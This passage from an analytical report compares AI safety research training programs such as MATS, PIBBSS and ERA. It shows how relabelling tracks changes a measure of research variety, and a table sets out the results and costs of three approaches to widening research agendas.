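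Finally, changes in a program's track labels can overstate or hide growth in the variety of its research. In Winter 2024-25, MATS had five tracks, and the effective number of tracks across its mentors was 4.7. The January 2027 program has seven tracks, but the same formula applied to the stream counts above gives 3.7, so the program appears to have narrowed. Most of the fall comes from relabelling, because MATS has since put interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control into a single Empirical track. If those three are also combined in the older figures, the effective number for Winter 2024-25 is 1.9, and the program appears to have widened.

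Neither comparison is exact, because one set of figures counts mentors and the other counts streams, some more than once. For Winter 2024-25, MATS also classified its mentors by whether they studied models from the inside or the outside, and whether their work was empirical or theoretical. If MATS kept categories like these the same from year to year, they would show more clearly whether a new track had brought in a new kind of research.

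The table sets the three approaches side by side.

| Approach | Examples | What it has produced | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the mix in a large program | MATS | Growth from one willing governance mentor in 2023 to 11 governance streams, and 15 streams in two new tracks | Fewer places for other agendas, and reliance on established advisers |
| Running separate programs | PIBBSS, Iliad, Dovetail, AI Safety Camp, ERA | More than 73 PIBBSS alumni, and an ERA cohort mostly working on governance | Separate staff and teaching, small scale, and a pull towards mainstream topics |
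| Helping people start agendas | Refine, "Neglected Approaches", MATS's founding track | More than 30 initiatives by MATS alumni before the founding track began, though not necessarily new agendas | Many failures for each success, and new organisations that need money |
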